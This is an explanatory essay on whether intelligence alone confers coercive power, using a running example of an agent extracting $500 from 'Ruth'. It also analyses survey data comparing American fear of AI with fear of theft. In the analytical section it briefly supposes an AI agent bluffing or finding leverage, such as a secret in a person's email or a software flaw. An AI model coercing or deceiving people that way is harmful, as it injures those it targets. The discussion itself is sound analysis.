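# Fear of AI, fear of theft, and the difference between intelligence and coercive power

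## Ways to get something from someone, and what each requires

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people ordinarily do by thinking, such as writing, programming or planning. Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. One worry is that it could get money, property or control from people who do not want to give them up. Surveys can measure both how afraid people are of this and how likely they think it is, which are separate questions. Whether it could happen depends on how anyone gets something from an unwilling person.

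A robber with a knife can get a wallet without being clever. A brilliant stranger who has no weapon, nothing to sell and no hold over anyone can ask for the same wallet and be refused. But fraudsters empty bank accounts with little more than a good story. Power here means the ability to get others to do what one wants, or to get resources, by any means. People disagree about how much power the stranger could gain by thinking.

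### Two meanings of intelligence

Some of that dispute is about what "intelligence" means. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter quote a definition of it as a mental capability that "involves the ability to reason, plan, solve problems", but they define it themselves as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The definitions they collected for *Universal Intelligence* (2007) include both kinds and one in between, "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals", which at least excludes physical strength, money and official position.

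If intelligence means the ability to achieve goals, then "intelligence brings power" is true by definition. A dictator who reliably gets what he wants then counts as more intelligent than any physicist, an implication that the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel criticizes in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026). Because the claim is true by definition, we can't infer from it whether a system that is very good at mathematics could get anybody's wallet.

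Legg and Hutter's formal version is more careful than the slogan. It tests every agent in the same set of environments, all those a computer could in principle simulate, and combines the rewards the agent earns into one score. Since all agents face the same starting conditions, the score reflects what they do and not what they own. But the score is theoretical, and nobody can use it to test real agents directly, as *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) acknowledges. A high score across all these environments is also little evidence of how an agent would do in a particular one where other people already control the money and access.

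Evidence can help answer the question only if "intelligence" means skill at solving problems, predicting and planning. The word has that meaning from here on, except where an author uses it to mean the ability to achieve goals.

### Five ways to get $500

Suppose an agent wants $500 from Ruth, who would rather keep it. The agent could be a person, a firm or an AI agent, meaning an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task.

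The agent can ask Ruth for what it wants and give her reasons. This is persuasion, which means changing what someone believes or wants by communication, without a threat or payment. A charity collector at the door needs Ruth to listen and trust him a little, and he needs a reason that matters to her. Intelligence helps him choose that reason and anticipate her objections, but it gives him no power over her if she shuts the door.

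Or he can offer a trade, if he has something she values at more than $500 and she trusts him to deliver it. Cleverness can help a good deal here, because an agent that can fix her roof or do her accounts can produce something to sell her. Trade also shades into coercion more easily than one might expect. The economist Paul Heyne, in a passage that Cafe Hayek's *Bonus Quotation of the Day* (2017) reproduces, contrasts an armed robber, who threatens to reduce his victim's options, with a cab driver who will not give a ride without a fare. Someone who turns the driver down has the same options as before.

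That test requires an agreed point of comparison, which philosophers call a baseline. Suppose a supplier who has delivered to Ruth's shop for years asks for an extra $500 and says he will otherwise stop. He is threatening her if she was entitled to count on the deliveries, and bargaining if he was always free to withhold them. According to Scott Anderson's *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, most accounts of coercion since Robert Nozick's 1969 essay rely on a baseline. An Alignment Forum post, *Extortion and trade negotiations*, describes a true threat as a game in which a victim who gives in ends up worse off than if the other party had left things alone, and the party making the threat would lose by carrying it out.

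Deception gets Ruth to pay by making her believe something false. For example, she receives an invoice for a repair that nobody did, and it looks like the invoices she usually pays. The agent needs a way to reach her and a story that fits what she already expects, and the deception works only if she doesn't check it. Cleverness may matter more here than in any other method, since lying well takes no more equipment than lying badly. Ruth can defeat the deception by checking the invoice against something the agent does not control, such as by phoning the real repair firm.

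Taking Ruth's money doesn't depend on her decision. A burglar empties the drawer, or someone breaks into her bank account. The agent needs access, enough strength or skill to beat whatever protects the money, and some way of keeping it afterwards. Cleverness helps more with cracking a weak password than with getting past a guard at a vault, which takes more than working out a solution.

The remaining way is coercion, which means getting Ruth to comply through a credible threat of harm. The robber with the knife succeeds this way, but the brilliant stranger seems to have no means of coercing her.

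### Brute force and threats

In "The Diplomacy of Violence", the first chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the American economist Thomas Schelling distinguishes between "taking what you want and making someone give it to you". The two can look alike, since either may involve an armed man. Taking something by brute force requires overcoming the other side's strength, regardless of what the other side wants. Coercion depends on what the other side wants and fears. Force succeeds when someone uses it, but the power to hurt works best when held back, because the victim gives in to avoid harm that has not happened yet.

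Schelling grants that taking something by force draws on skill and ingenuity as well as strength. But force, unlike threats, "can only accomplish what requires no collaboration". In his example, an officer making an arrest can knock a man out, but to get him to jail on foot, the officer uses a hold that hurts unless the man walks. In Ruth's case, force will get the cash in the drawer but not her signature on a transfer or a month of her work.

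The most obvious requirement for a threat is a means of doing harm. The political scientist Reid Pauly writes in *The Art of Coercion* (2025), "A mugger without a gun plainly cannot credibly threaten to shoot." The means need not be expensive or sophisticated. Schelling remarks in the original preface to *Arms and Influence*, quoted in Isegoria's *The power to hurt is a kind of bargaining power* (2026), that a house takes several man-years to build, but any delinquent who can afford matches can burn it down in an hour.

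Besides having the means to carry out a threat, the agent needs the victim to believe that it might do so. This can be difficult because carrying out a threat usually leaves the threatener worse off. In an example from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on how threats work, Alice demands $1,000 from Bob and can press a button that destroys $10,000 of his money but costs her $500. If Bob refuses, pressing the button would only make Alice poorer, so he has reason to doubt that she would do it. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture first given in 1959, describes four ways to make a threat more believable. The threatener can bind himself irrevocably, put up a forfeit that he loses if he backs down, leave the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear irrational himself.

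A real robbery illustrates the last of these. In his InvestSMART column *The art of blackmail* (2013), the economist Tim Harford describes an old lady who walked into a bank in December 1958 with a glass of colourless liquid and a note saying it was acid. Throwing it would have gained her nothing except a longer sentence, so a quick-thinking teller might have refused, but the teller paid. When police arrested her at a second robbery, the glass held tap water. Her threat had worked without any means of harm because the teller could not be sure she was bluffing.

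Schelling points out that for coercion to work, the coercer must also know what the victim treasures and what scares him, and the victim must know which act will bring the harm and which will avert it. A driver who bullies his way through a junction relies on other drivers to see him and to value their own cars. Schelling notes that this tactic fails against a vehicle with nobody in it.

Coercion also requires assurance, the promise that complying will end the matter. If Ruth expects the agent to hurt her whatever she does, she may as well keep her $500. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, tested this by having 1,028 Americans read about an imaginary crisis in which China demands that the United States recognise its claim to islands that Japan administers. The researchers randomly varied which side was militarily stronger in the region and whether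 China had kept to an earlier territorial deal with Vietnam. People were more willing to accept the demand when both the threat and the assurance were credible. Greater Chinese power made the threat more believable but the assurance less so. The assurance was more believable when China had kept to the Vietnam deal.

The public's answers to questions about a hypothetical crisis are weak evidence of how anyone behaves when threatened with a knife. The reasoning about power is harder to dismiss, because it applies to any party strong enough to come back and demand more. It also fits the historical record that Pauly reviews, in which American threats worked 18, 29 or 31 percent of the time, depending on the count. Those figures probably understate what power can do, because they leave out governments that give way before anyone threatens them. Still, the strongest state in the world often made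 threats without getting what it asked for.

### When it pays to give in

Cebul and colleagues reduce the victim's problem to two questions: how likely is the harm if I resist, and how likely is the other side to leave me alone if I comply? With numbers attached, the answers give a simple rule. Let *c* be what complying costs Ruth and *h* the size of the harm, both in dollars. Let *p1* be the chance of the harm after she refuses and *p2* its chance after she complies. Refusing costs her *p1* × *h* on average. Complying costs *c* for certain, plus *p2* × *h*, because the agent may hurt her anyway. She does better by complying when

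*c* < (*p1* − *p2*) × *h*

Say the agent demands $500 and threatens $10,000 in damage. Ruth puts the chance of damage at 0.60 if she refuses and 0.05 if she pays. Paying therefore reduces her expected damage by 0.55 × $10,000, or $5,500. That is more than $500, so she pays. Her total expected loss is $1,000 if she pays and $6,000 if she refuses. The agent could have demanded almost eleven times as much, and she would still have paid.

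A weaker assurance can make the same threat fail. If Ruth comes to think that the chance of damage after paying is 0.56, the right-hand side falls to $400 and she keeps her money. On Pauly's account, Iraq in the 1990s was close to this position. Its leaders had concluded that no amount of compliance would lift the sanctions, and Saddam Hussein told his advisers that the choice was sanctions with weapons inspectors or sanctions without them.

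An agent that Ruth knows cannot do harm is in an even weaker position. Her refusal does not raise the chance of anything bad, so *p1* equals *p2*, the right-hand side is zero, and even the smallest demand is not worth meeting. The brilliant stranger is in this position, and being more brilliant would still leave *p1* equal to *p2*.

But the probabilities are Ruth's beliefs, which can be wrong, so a clever but harmless agent can bluff. The old lady had no chance of burning the teller with tap water, but the teller thought she might. The agent can also look for a real means of harm, perhaps a secret in Ruth's email or a fault in the software that runs her shop. Even a secret may not be enough. Harford reports the judge Richard Posner's point that a blackmail victim who is not a criminal can threaten to go to the police. If the agent can neither bluff nor find a real means of harm, it has to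 get the money in one of the other four ways.

The rule describes a person who weighs costs, but real people also refuse out of anger or pride. Some refusals that look like pride are calculated. The political scientist Todd Sechser, whose work Cebul and colleagues build on, argues that weak states resist strong ones to earn a reputation for toughness that will discourage the next demand. Ruth might refuse for the same reason if she expects the agent to return next month, because paying now would then cost her more than $500.

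### Authority and institutions

The tax office gets $500 from Ruth by sending her a letter. The official who signs it has authority, which is power that others accept as legitimate because of an office, a law or a grant of trust. She need not be strong or especially clever, and she may never have threatened anyone. Her office is part of an institution, a lasting set of rules and roles such as a court, a bank, a market, a firm or a government. Ruth faces a penalty if she ignores the letter, but that threat rests on the state's power rather than the official's own.

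Institutions also make some of the five ways easier or harder for everyone else to use. Thomas Hobbes argued in 1651 that whoever performs first under a contract has no assurance that the other side will follow, unless some power can compel it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* also quotes his claim that there is no property without such a power. The encyclopedia's *Supplement to Coercion* observes that merchants and customers exchange goods because the law stops them from simply taking them. Harford writes that banks responded to robbers with glasses of water by starting to install locks and alarms that staff could not override, since a teller loses little by handing over the bank's money. These measures made frightening the teller less useful to a robber.

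Authority also has limits. John Locke held that if an officer has a valid warrant to arrest a man in the street but breaks into his house to serve it, the man may resist him as a thief and a robber. The power to collect taxes or make arrests belongs to the office and extends only as far as the office allows. A stranger who reasons better than the tax official cannot send Ruth the letter unless somebody appoints him to the job or Ruth mistakes him for the official.

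## How many people fear AI, and how many fear theft

Chapman University has surveyed Americans about their fears since 2014. It asks the same people about AI and theft, and offers the same four answers: very afraid, afraid, slightly afraid and not afraid. In 2025, 49.2% were afraid or very afraid of AI replacing people in the workforce, while 37.5% were afraid or very afraid of property theft, according to *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025).

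More Americans fear AI than fear having their belongings stolen. But the list also includes identity theft, at 50.7%, and credit card fraud, at 48.8%, and fear of AI was about as common as fear of either.

### How solid the numbers are

*Survey of American Fears Methods Report* (Rapoport, Kline and Enterline, 2025) describes how the polling firm SSRS collected the answers. Between 24 March and 8 April 2025, 1,015 adults filled in a questionnaire online. They belonged to a panel that SSRS recruits mostly by picking home addresses at random, which is better than letting anyone answer a web poll. About half of the panel members SSRS invited took part, but most people SSRS approaches never join the panel, and counting them lowers the response rate to 2%. SSRS weights the answers to match the adult population in age, education, party and several other respects. Weighting doesn't help if fearful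 people are more or less willing than others to answer surveys.

The margin of error for a single percentage is 3.6 points. The margin for the difference between two percentages is larger. If the AI and theft answers had come from two separate samples of this size, it would be

1.96 × √(1.35 × (0.492 × 0.508 + 0.375 × 0.625) / 1,015) ≈ 0.050

or about 5 points. The 1.35 allows for the precision that weighting costs. The gap between AI and theft of property is 11.7 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation for it. AI's differences from identity theft (1.5 points) and credit card fraud (0.4 points) are far too small to mean anything.

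The comparison also depends on how afraid someone has to be before they count. These are the percentages for three possible cut-offs, worked out from the full set of answers that Rapoport and colleagues published:

| Fear in 2025 | Very afraid | Afraid or very afraid | At least slightly afraid |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI replacing people in the workforce | 23.9 | 49.2 | 78.7 |
| Identity theft | 21.2 | 50.7 | 81.9 |
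| Credit card fraud | 19.2 | 48.8 | 78.4 |
| Theft of property | 14.7 | 37.5 | 72.6 |
| Technology that I don't understand | 10.9 | 25.9 | 58.5 |

More people feared AI than theft of property at every cut-off, but the gap falls to about 6 points when slight fear is included. Unease about unfamiliar technology seems to be only part of the fear of AI, since about half as many people were afraid of technology they don't understand (last row).

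None of these figures shows how many individuals fear AI more than theft. The blog Joyful Public Speaking (2025) points out that Chapman's list ranks fears by how many people have them, not by how strong they are. For example, someone who is afraid of AI and very afraid of burglars counts once toward each total.

If 49.2% of respondents were afraid of AI and only 37.5% were afraid of theft, at least 11.7% must have been afraid of AI but not theft. That share could be as high as 49.2%, if no one was afraid of both. The share afraid of theft but not AI could be anywhere from zero to 37.5%. So at least one respondent in nine was more afraid of AI than of having property stolen, but these totals aren't enough to tell whether most were.

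### Harm to me and harm to everyone

The two questions also differ in wording. For theft, Chapman asked, "How afraid are you of being the victim of the following crimes?" For AI, it asked how afraid people were of AI "replacing people in the workforce". The theft question is about harm to the respondent, while the AI question is about a change in society. One respondent in five was retired and had no job to lose to AI, but could still be afraid for a grandchild or for the country.

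Other items in the same survey give an idea of how much this matters. Chapman asked the same people about terrorism twice, on the same scale. 42.0% were afraid or very afraid when terrorism was listed among crimes they might be the victim of, and 49.9% were when "a terrorist attack" was in a list of events. The danger was nearly the same, yet the figures are 8 points apart. The difference is larger for illness, with 41.2% afraid of becoming seriously ill and 58.9% afraid that people they love would.

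The pattern is similar for work. About 32% of all respondents were afraid or very afraid of being unemployed themselves, well below the 49.2% who feared AI replacing people. Chapman's published list gives 44.6% for unemployment, but that figure excludes the 28% who said the question didn't apply to them. The AI question didn't offer that answer, so its total includes retired people who weren't afraid of AI.

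Much of the gap between fear of AI and fear of property theft may come from asking about society in one case and about the respondent in the other. If this wording affects fear of AI as much as it affects fear of terrorism, by 8 points, it would account for about two-thirds of the gap, but nobody knows whether it does. A fairer test would ask people how afraid they are of losing their own job to AI and of losing their own property to a thief. Chapman did not ask about losing one's own job to AI in 2025.

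Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 10* (2024) found that 42.4% of respondents feared credit card fraud but only 30.1% feared financial fraud, although credit card fraud is a kind of financial fraud. Perhaps credit card fraud is easier to picture. "Theft of property" is also a fairly abstract phrase, and more people might have said they feared it if the question had mentioned a car or a phone. But break-ins are easy to picture, and about as many people feared them (36.4%) as feared theft of property (36.3%). Fewer (31.3%) feared mugging, the only item on the list in which a thief confronts the victim to get money.

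### Why AI jumped up the rankings

News reports about the survey usually give each fear's rank, and fears about AI rose sharply in the 2026 ranking. Chapman questioned more than 1,200 people that spring. Popular Science reported that AI harming the political process ranked third among all fears, at 51.9%, and AI hurting the economy ranked seventh, at 49.7%. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* reported that fears about AI had entered the top ten for the first time.

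The percentages hardly show a sudden rise in fear. In 2025, AI replacing people in the workforce ranked 17th at 49.2%, while government tracking of personal data ranked tenth at 52.7%. With their 2026 percentages, AI hurting the economy would also have ranked 17th on the 2025 list and AI harming the political process 13th, both outside the top ten.

AI rose in the ranking partly because other fears fell. Fear of corrupt government officials, which ranked first in both 2025 and 2026, dropped from 69.1% to 61.1%, and fear of loved ones becoming seriously ill from 58.9% to 51.8%. Fourteen fears were each shared by more than half of respondents in 2025, but at most six were in 2026. Swings like this have happened before. In Chapman University's (2024) key findings, the sociologist Ed Day said that the overall level of fear is more interesting than the top ten. In 2015 only corrupt officials frightened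 more than half of respondents, but by 2018 all of the top ten fears did.

The other reason is that Chapman asked more questions about AI, which gave AI more chances to reach the top ten. Only one item on the 2025 list named AI. The 2026 survey had at least five, covering politics, the economy, the environment, jobs and personal relationships. The two that reached the top ten were new. The jobs item, which Chapman had asked about before, finished outside the top ten, though Marketplace places it in the top 25. Since it ranked below the seventh item, it can't have scored more than 49.7%, so it rose by half a point at most and may well have fallen.

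Popular Science also wrongly reported that 2026 was the first year Chapman asked about AI. The jobs item was on the 2024 list, at 46.8%, and on the 2025 list. The error may have come from Chapman University's *Chapman Survey of American Fears Wave 10 (2024) and Wave 11 (2025)* (2025), a table comparing the two years that has no 2024 figure for AI. The omission looks like a clerical slip, because the table also lacks a 2024 figure for the collapse of the electrical grid, which was on the 2024 list at 48.8%.

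Between 2024 and 2025, fear of AI replacing people rose by 2.4 points and fear of theft of property rose by 1.2, both small enough to be due to chance. Fear of credit card fraud, a kind of theft, rose by 6.4 points, which is probably a real increase. This is the only period for which all three fears can be compared.

Small differences within a single year's ranking are no more reliable. Popular Science rightly warns that the 2026 margin of error, 3.79 points, is too large to establish the order of the third to tenth fears. AI harming the political process, for example, ranked only one tenth of a point above loved ones becoming seriously ill.

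### Being worried and expecting it to happen

A second survey shows how much measured fear of theft depends on the question. *Fear of Crime in the U.S.* (Lopez and Graham, 2026) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults about 27 offences, which the polling company YouGov conducted for the Council on Criminal Justice, a research organisation. Lopez and Graham asked how worried people were rather than how afraid, because some feel vulnerable admitting to fear and deny it.

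Financial crimes and burglary worried the most people. 77% were at least a little worried about identity theft, 71% about online theft, and 71% about a break-in while they were out, compared with 43% about murder. Most of this worry was mild or moderate. For identity theft, 32% were "a little worried", 20% were very or extremely worried, and 25% were in between.

Someone can therefore use the same answers to report, correctly, that 77%, 45% or 20% of Americans worry about identity theft. Compared with Chapman's 49.2% for AI, the 20% makes identity theft look far less frightening than AI, while the 77% makes it look far more frightening. On Chapman's own scale, the two were level. "A little worried" is also a low threshold, since 34% of respondents were at least that worried about being struck by lightning.

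The researchers then asked about perceived risk, meaning how likely people think a harm is. According to the methodology supplement to the Council on Criminal Justice's *Fear of Crime in the U.S.* (2026), people first rated how worried they were that someone would try to commit each crime against them in the next year, and then how likely they thought that was. The crimes, the period and the number of possible answers were the same for both questions, so differences between the two sets of answers should mostly reflect the difference between worrying about a crime and expecting it.

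For some crimes, perceived risk and worry were close. About one person in five thought identity theft was likely or very likely to happen to them, and one in five was very or extremely worried about it. Verbal harassment ranked first for perceived risk, with 23% thinking it likely, but only eighth for worry, with 12% very or extremely worried. More people were very or extremely worried about murder (10%) than thought it likely (6%).

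This makes sense if people worry about how bad something would be as well as how likely it is. In the last section, Ruth weighed a threat by multiplying the chance of harm by its size. An even chance of losing $20 costs her $10 on average, while a 1% chance of losing $5,000 costs her $50. If she worries in proportion, the less likely loss will worry her more. Most people don't do this calculation, but it shows why someone can be very worried about murder without misjudging the odds.

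Crimes that ranked high for worry generally also ranked high for perceived risk. The ranks for murder, being punched and being slapped differed by ten places or more, among the largest differences. Being slapped ranked 26th for worry and 16th for risk. The Council on Criminal Justice advises against treating these differences as the size of a gap between fear and risk, because the two questions measure different things. For example, subtracting 6% from 10% does not show that 4% of Americans worry about murder irrationally.

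As with illness in the Chapman survey, people worried more about those close to them than about themselves. About 31% often or very often worried about a family member becoming a victim of crime, while 18% worried that often about becoming one themselves. Asking respondents only about their own property would miss this part of the fear of theft.

Chapman's 2025 survey measured how afraid people were, but not how likely they thought any of the harms were. The Council's survey measured both, but AI was not among the 27 offences and nine other worries it covered, such as losing one's job or having a health crisis. So the 49.2% who feared AI replacing people may include some who thought it nearly certain and others who thought it unlikely but disastrous. The figure doesn't show that Americans expect harm from AI more than they expect to be robbed. Perceived risk also doesn't show how often theft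 happens, which requires crime data.

The Council's sample is also weaker in how its respondents were recruited. YouGov's respondents had volunteered to take surveys, and the company chose and weighted them to resemble the adult population, while Chapman's came from a panel recruited mainly at random. Both surveys covered only the United States, so we can't use them to compare the two fears in countries with more theft or less AI.

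### What people are afraid AI will do

"Fear of AI" covers several fears, and few of those in the Chapman survey involve a machine taking anyone's property. The 2026 items that Marketplace and Popular Science describe are about harm to politics, the economy, the environment, work and relationships. David Brancaccio of Marketplace said the two in the top ten were less about robots stealing jobs than about effects on the whole economic and political system. People could have either fear without thinking that AI will ever act against anyone's wishes. For example, they might fear that politicians will use it to spread false stories, or that investors will put too much money into it.

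Marketplace also reported that respondents were more worried than hopeful about companies using technology to monitor employees, and about people forming romantic relationships with AI. Monitoring adds to the power an employer already has over employees. Users choose their relationships with AI, so the worry there may be about dependence rather than force.

Many of the most common fears in 2025 were also about people who use technology against others. Cyberterrorism frightened 55.9% of respondents, government tracking of personal data 52.7%, and corporate tracking 50.7%. The most common fear of all was of corrupt officials, whose power comes from their office. A person could have all of these fears without having a view on whether intelligence alone gives anyone power.

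Some fear of AI is fear of theft. A fraudster might use AI to write the false repair invoice that Ruth receives, or to imitate her son's voice on the telephone. Her fear counts as fear of crime if Chapman asks her about fraud, but the same fear may count as fear of AI if Chapman asks her about AI. Questions about identity theft don't specify the thief's tools, so the 50.7% doesn't show how many respondents were thinking of AI. As thieves use AI more, it will make less sense to ask whether people fear AI or theft more.

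A person who fears this kind of fraud already fears that AI could help someone get money from an unwilling owner. But here a human thief uses the AI, chooses the victim and keeps the money. Fear of an AI that pursues resources for itself is different. Chapman's 2025 list had no item about that fear, and neither Marketplace nor Popular Science mentions one in the 2026 survey, so we can't tell from these figures how common it is.

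## How people come to fear AI

Specialists usually define risk as the chance of harm multiplied by its size, which is how Ruth weighed a threat. Kasperson et al. (1988) point out that most people have a much broader idea of risk, which includes whether they chose to take it, whether they can do anything about it, how familiar it is and whether it could cause a catastrophe. AI differs from burglary on most of these counts, so people might fear it more even if they expected to lose the same amount from either.

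### Dread and unfamiliarity

In 1978, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues tried to measure these other influences. They asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. They also studied nine characteristics of each risk, including whether people take it voluntarily, how new it is and how much dread it causes.

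Many of these ratings rise and fall together. For example, a danger that people rate as deadly usually gets a high rating for dread too. Researchers use a statistical technique called factor analysis to combine such ratings into a few broader scales. The 1978 ratings fitted two scales, which psychologists now call dread and unknown. Deadly and catastrophic dangers score high on dread. Dangers that are new, or that scientists or the people exposed to them don't understand, score high on unknown. The two scales form the axes of a map of dangers, which Slovic made widely known in a 1987 article.

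Burglary would presumably score low on both scales, since it is ancient and rarely kills anyone. A new technology that few people understand and that might cause a disaster would score high on both.

Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, tried the method on 1,004 risks, including AI. They had 1,506 people rate how risky or safe each one was, and another 2,360 people rate the nine characteristics. The nine average ratings alone predicted about 82% of the variation in how risky people thought the items were. But the two-scale map turned out to be too simple, because the dread scale accounted for most of the prediction, and ratings of newness and familiarity were linked to dread at least as closely as to the second scale. This makes it hard to say how much unfamiliarity adds by itself. Hussain and colleagues finished collecting ratings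 on 10 October 2022, seven weeks before ChatGPT came out, so their data can't show how people rate AI now.

The map also describes populations better than individuals. *What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) revisited the 1978 study, and *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies* (Sokolowska and Rey, 2025) did so again with 382 people and 24 activities and technologies, including newer concerns such as fake news. The two scales reappeared in the 2025 study's averaged answers, but individual answers supported them only modestly. Dread may therefore help explain why people in general fear one technology more than another, but not why Ruth fears AI and her neighbour doesn't.

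Control may need to be measured separately. In *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026), lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a third factor for half of the risks studied. This could matter a good deal for AI, because Ruth has no say in whether her bank or her government uses it, whereas she can buy a better lock to keep out thieves.

Research on AI itself has looked more at how people weigh risks against benefits. People generally see technologies they find useful as safer, and Sokolowska and Rey found this relationship to be very strong. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) compared how the public and academic AI experts judge uses of AI. In their overall opinions, the public gave risk about half as much weight as benefit, and the experts gave it about a third as much. Dolan (2025), in *A major new study charts the surprising ways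 people weigh AI’s risks*, likewise reports that usefulness influenced people's evaluations of AI more than fear of harm did. However, these findings concern whether people like AI, and someone can like a technology and still be afraid of it.

*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) comes closer to measuring fear. It asked American voters and AI experts how likely 18 AI-related dangers were and how much damage each would do. The voters thought the dangers more likely than the experts did. They also thought misuse, such as terrorists with AI weapons, would be especially damaging compared with the other dangers. That fits the idea of dread, since such an attack would be deadly and its victims could do little about it. The finding also suggests that AI doesn't have a single place on the map. A program that recommends films and one that helps build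 a weapon are both AI, so people answering a survey about "AI" have to decide which kind to consider.

### Risk to society and risk to oneself

Most people learn about burglary partly from their own and their neighbours' losses, but they learn about AI's effect on elections almost entirely from the media. In 1984, Tom Tyler and Fay Lomax Cook published three studies suggesting that this difference matters. They found that media reports mainly changed how serious or common people thought a problem was in society, and had much less influence on how people judged their own risk.

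After reading about a wave of burglaries in another city, Ruth may decide that burglary is a worse national problem than she had thought. She may still think her own house is as safe as before, because she knows her street and the article wasn't about it.

Tyler and Cook studied other risks, long before today's news about AI. If their finding holds for AI, heavy coverage should make people afraid for the country more than for themselves. Chapman's 2025 figures fit this prediction, because far more people feared AI replacing workers than feared being unemployed themselves. These figures are weak evidence, since people lose jobs for many reasons besides AI and the survey didn't measure what anyone had read.

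The same reasoning suggests that Chapman's comparison understates fear of theft, since news reports make people afraid for society more than they make them afraid of being victims. If Chapman asked how afraid people were of theft in the country as a whole, the figure might well be higher.

Some people may be starting to fear AI for personal reasons. According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), adults under 30 are the most likely to think AI will be bad for society and the most likely to think it will be bad for them. For example, a graduate who believes that software rejected her job application has a reason to fear AI that comes from her own life rather than the news.

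Researchers would have to measure both fears to find out whether the media affect them differently. *Suspicious of AI?*, a study of conspiracy beliefs about AI, has three questions about threats to the individual and three about threats to society, all answered on a scale from 1 to 7. In one item, people rate whether they are "often scared" that something will happen to them because of AI, and in another, whether they "worry" that something bad will happen to society. Being often scared is a stronger reaction than worrying, so a difference between those two answers could come from the wording. A better test would use the same words for both fears and show news about AI to randomly chosen participants.

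### Frequent worry and general unease

It is also unclear how much time people who say they are "often scared" spend being afraid. In 2009, the criminologists Stephen Farrall, Jonathan Jackson and Emily Gray distinguished two things that surveys call fear of crime. Some people have frequent episodes of worry, such as lying awake after a noise downstairs. Others have a more diffuse unease, in which concern about crime expresses a wider sense that society is changing for the worse. Someone with this unease may tell an interviewer that she is afraid of crime although she hasn't worried about a burglar for months.

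Their work was about crime, but fear of AI could take the same two forms. A translator might worry whenever a client is slow to reply, because she suspects the client has switched to software. A retired teacher might rarely think about AI but still tell a survey he is afraid of it, because to him AI represents changes in the country that he dislikes.

Most of the AI surveys described so far can't distinguish between these two people. Chapman asks how afraid people are, but not when they last felt afraid or how often. Pew measures people's general attitude by asking whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. The "often scared" item in *Suspicious of AI?* comes closer to measuring episodes of fear, but someone can agree with it without remembering a particular one.

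In the Council on Criminal Justice's survey, 18% of Americans often or very often worried about becoming a victim of crime. We have no matching figure for AI, and the share who worry about it that often could be much lower than Chapman's 49.2%. If so, more people could fear AI than theft, even if people worry about theft more often.

Diffuse fear can still have consequences. The retired teacher may vote for a candidate who promises to restrict AI, or refuse to let his doctor use it. But his answer is poor evidence about what AI is likely to do, because much of what bothers him may have little to do with AI.

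The cultural theory of risk, a related idea that the anthropologist Mary Douglas helped develop, holds that people's fears follow from their views of how society should work, so someone who sees one technology as threatening will tend to see others that way. A survey could test this by checking whether the people who fear AI also fear, say, nuclear power. Overall percentages can't show this, for the same reason they can't show how many people fear AI more than theft.

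### Headlines and expert warnings

In May 2023, leading AI scientists and heads of AI companies signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Critics objected that such warnings distract from harm AI is already doing, such as biased decisions and faked pornography, and that this distraction suits technology companies.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 different people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi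 had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing different kinds of harm, how likely each harm was within ten years and how significant it would be. The table shows how much reading the existential headlines changed the average rating, compared with reading nothing.

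| What participants judged | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The asterisks mark results that remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests a few will look significant by chance.

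The existential headlines made AI seem more capable of catastrophe, by about a quarter of a step on a five-step scale. If they also distracted people from immediate harms, the other rows should show clear falls, but only one does. In May, readers of the existential headlines thought immediate harms would have less impact, though this result narrowly missed significance after the correction. It didn't recur in June, when the sample was larger and each participant rated more statements. The experiments are therefore good evidence against a large and consistent distraction effect, although a small one remains possible.

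These findings are weaker evidence of how fear of AI builds up over years. Reading five headlines once is very different from following the news since 2023, and believing AI can do something isn't the same as fearing it. Participants also came from a paid online panel. The researchers balanced them by sex and political views, but people who take online surveys may know more about AI than most.

Talk of extinction could also distract research funders and regulators. A small agency can't investigate two problems as easily as a person can worry about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human-like, accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against distraction in individuals, but notes that it leaves open whether talk of extinction affects research funding or what regulators pay attention to.

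Hoes and Gilardi's participants thought AI less capable of causing existential harm than immediate harm, and less likely to cause it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people to find ones that would move the public to act. It argues that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public pressure, partly because people avoid thinking about death and partly because the warnings don't connect to their own lives. Concern rose more with messages about nearby harms, such as losing work or damage to mental health. The researchers want to mobilise people, so they have a stake in finding messages that work, but their result agrees with the priorities Hoes and Gilardi's participants reported.

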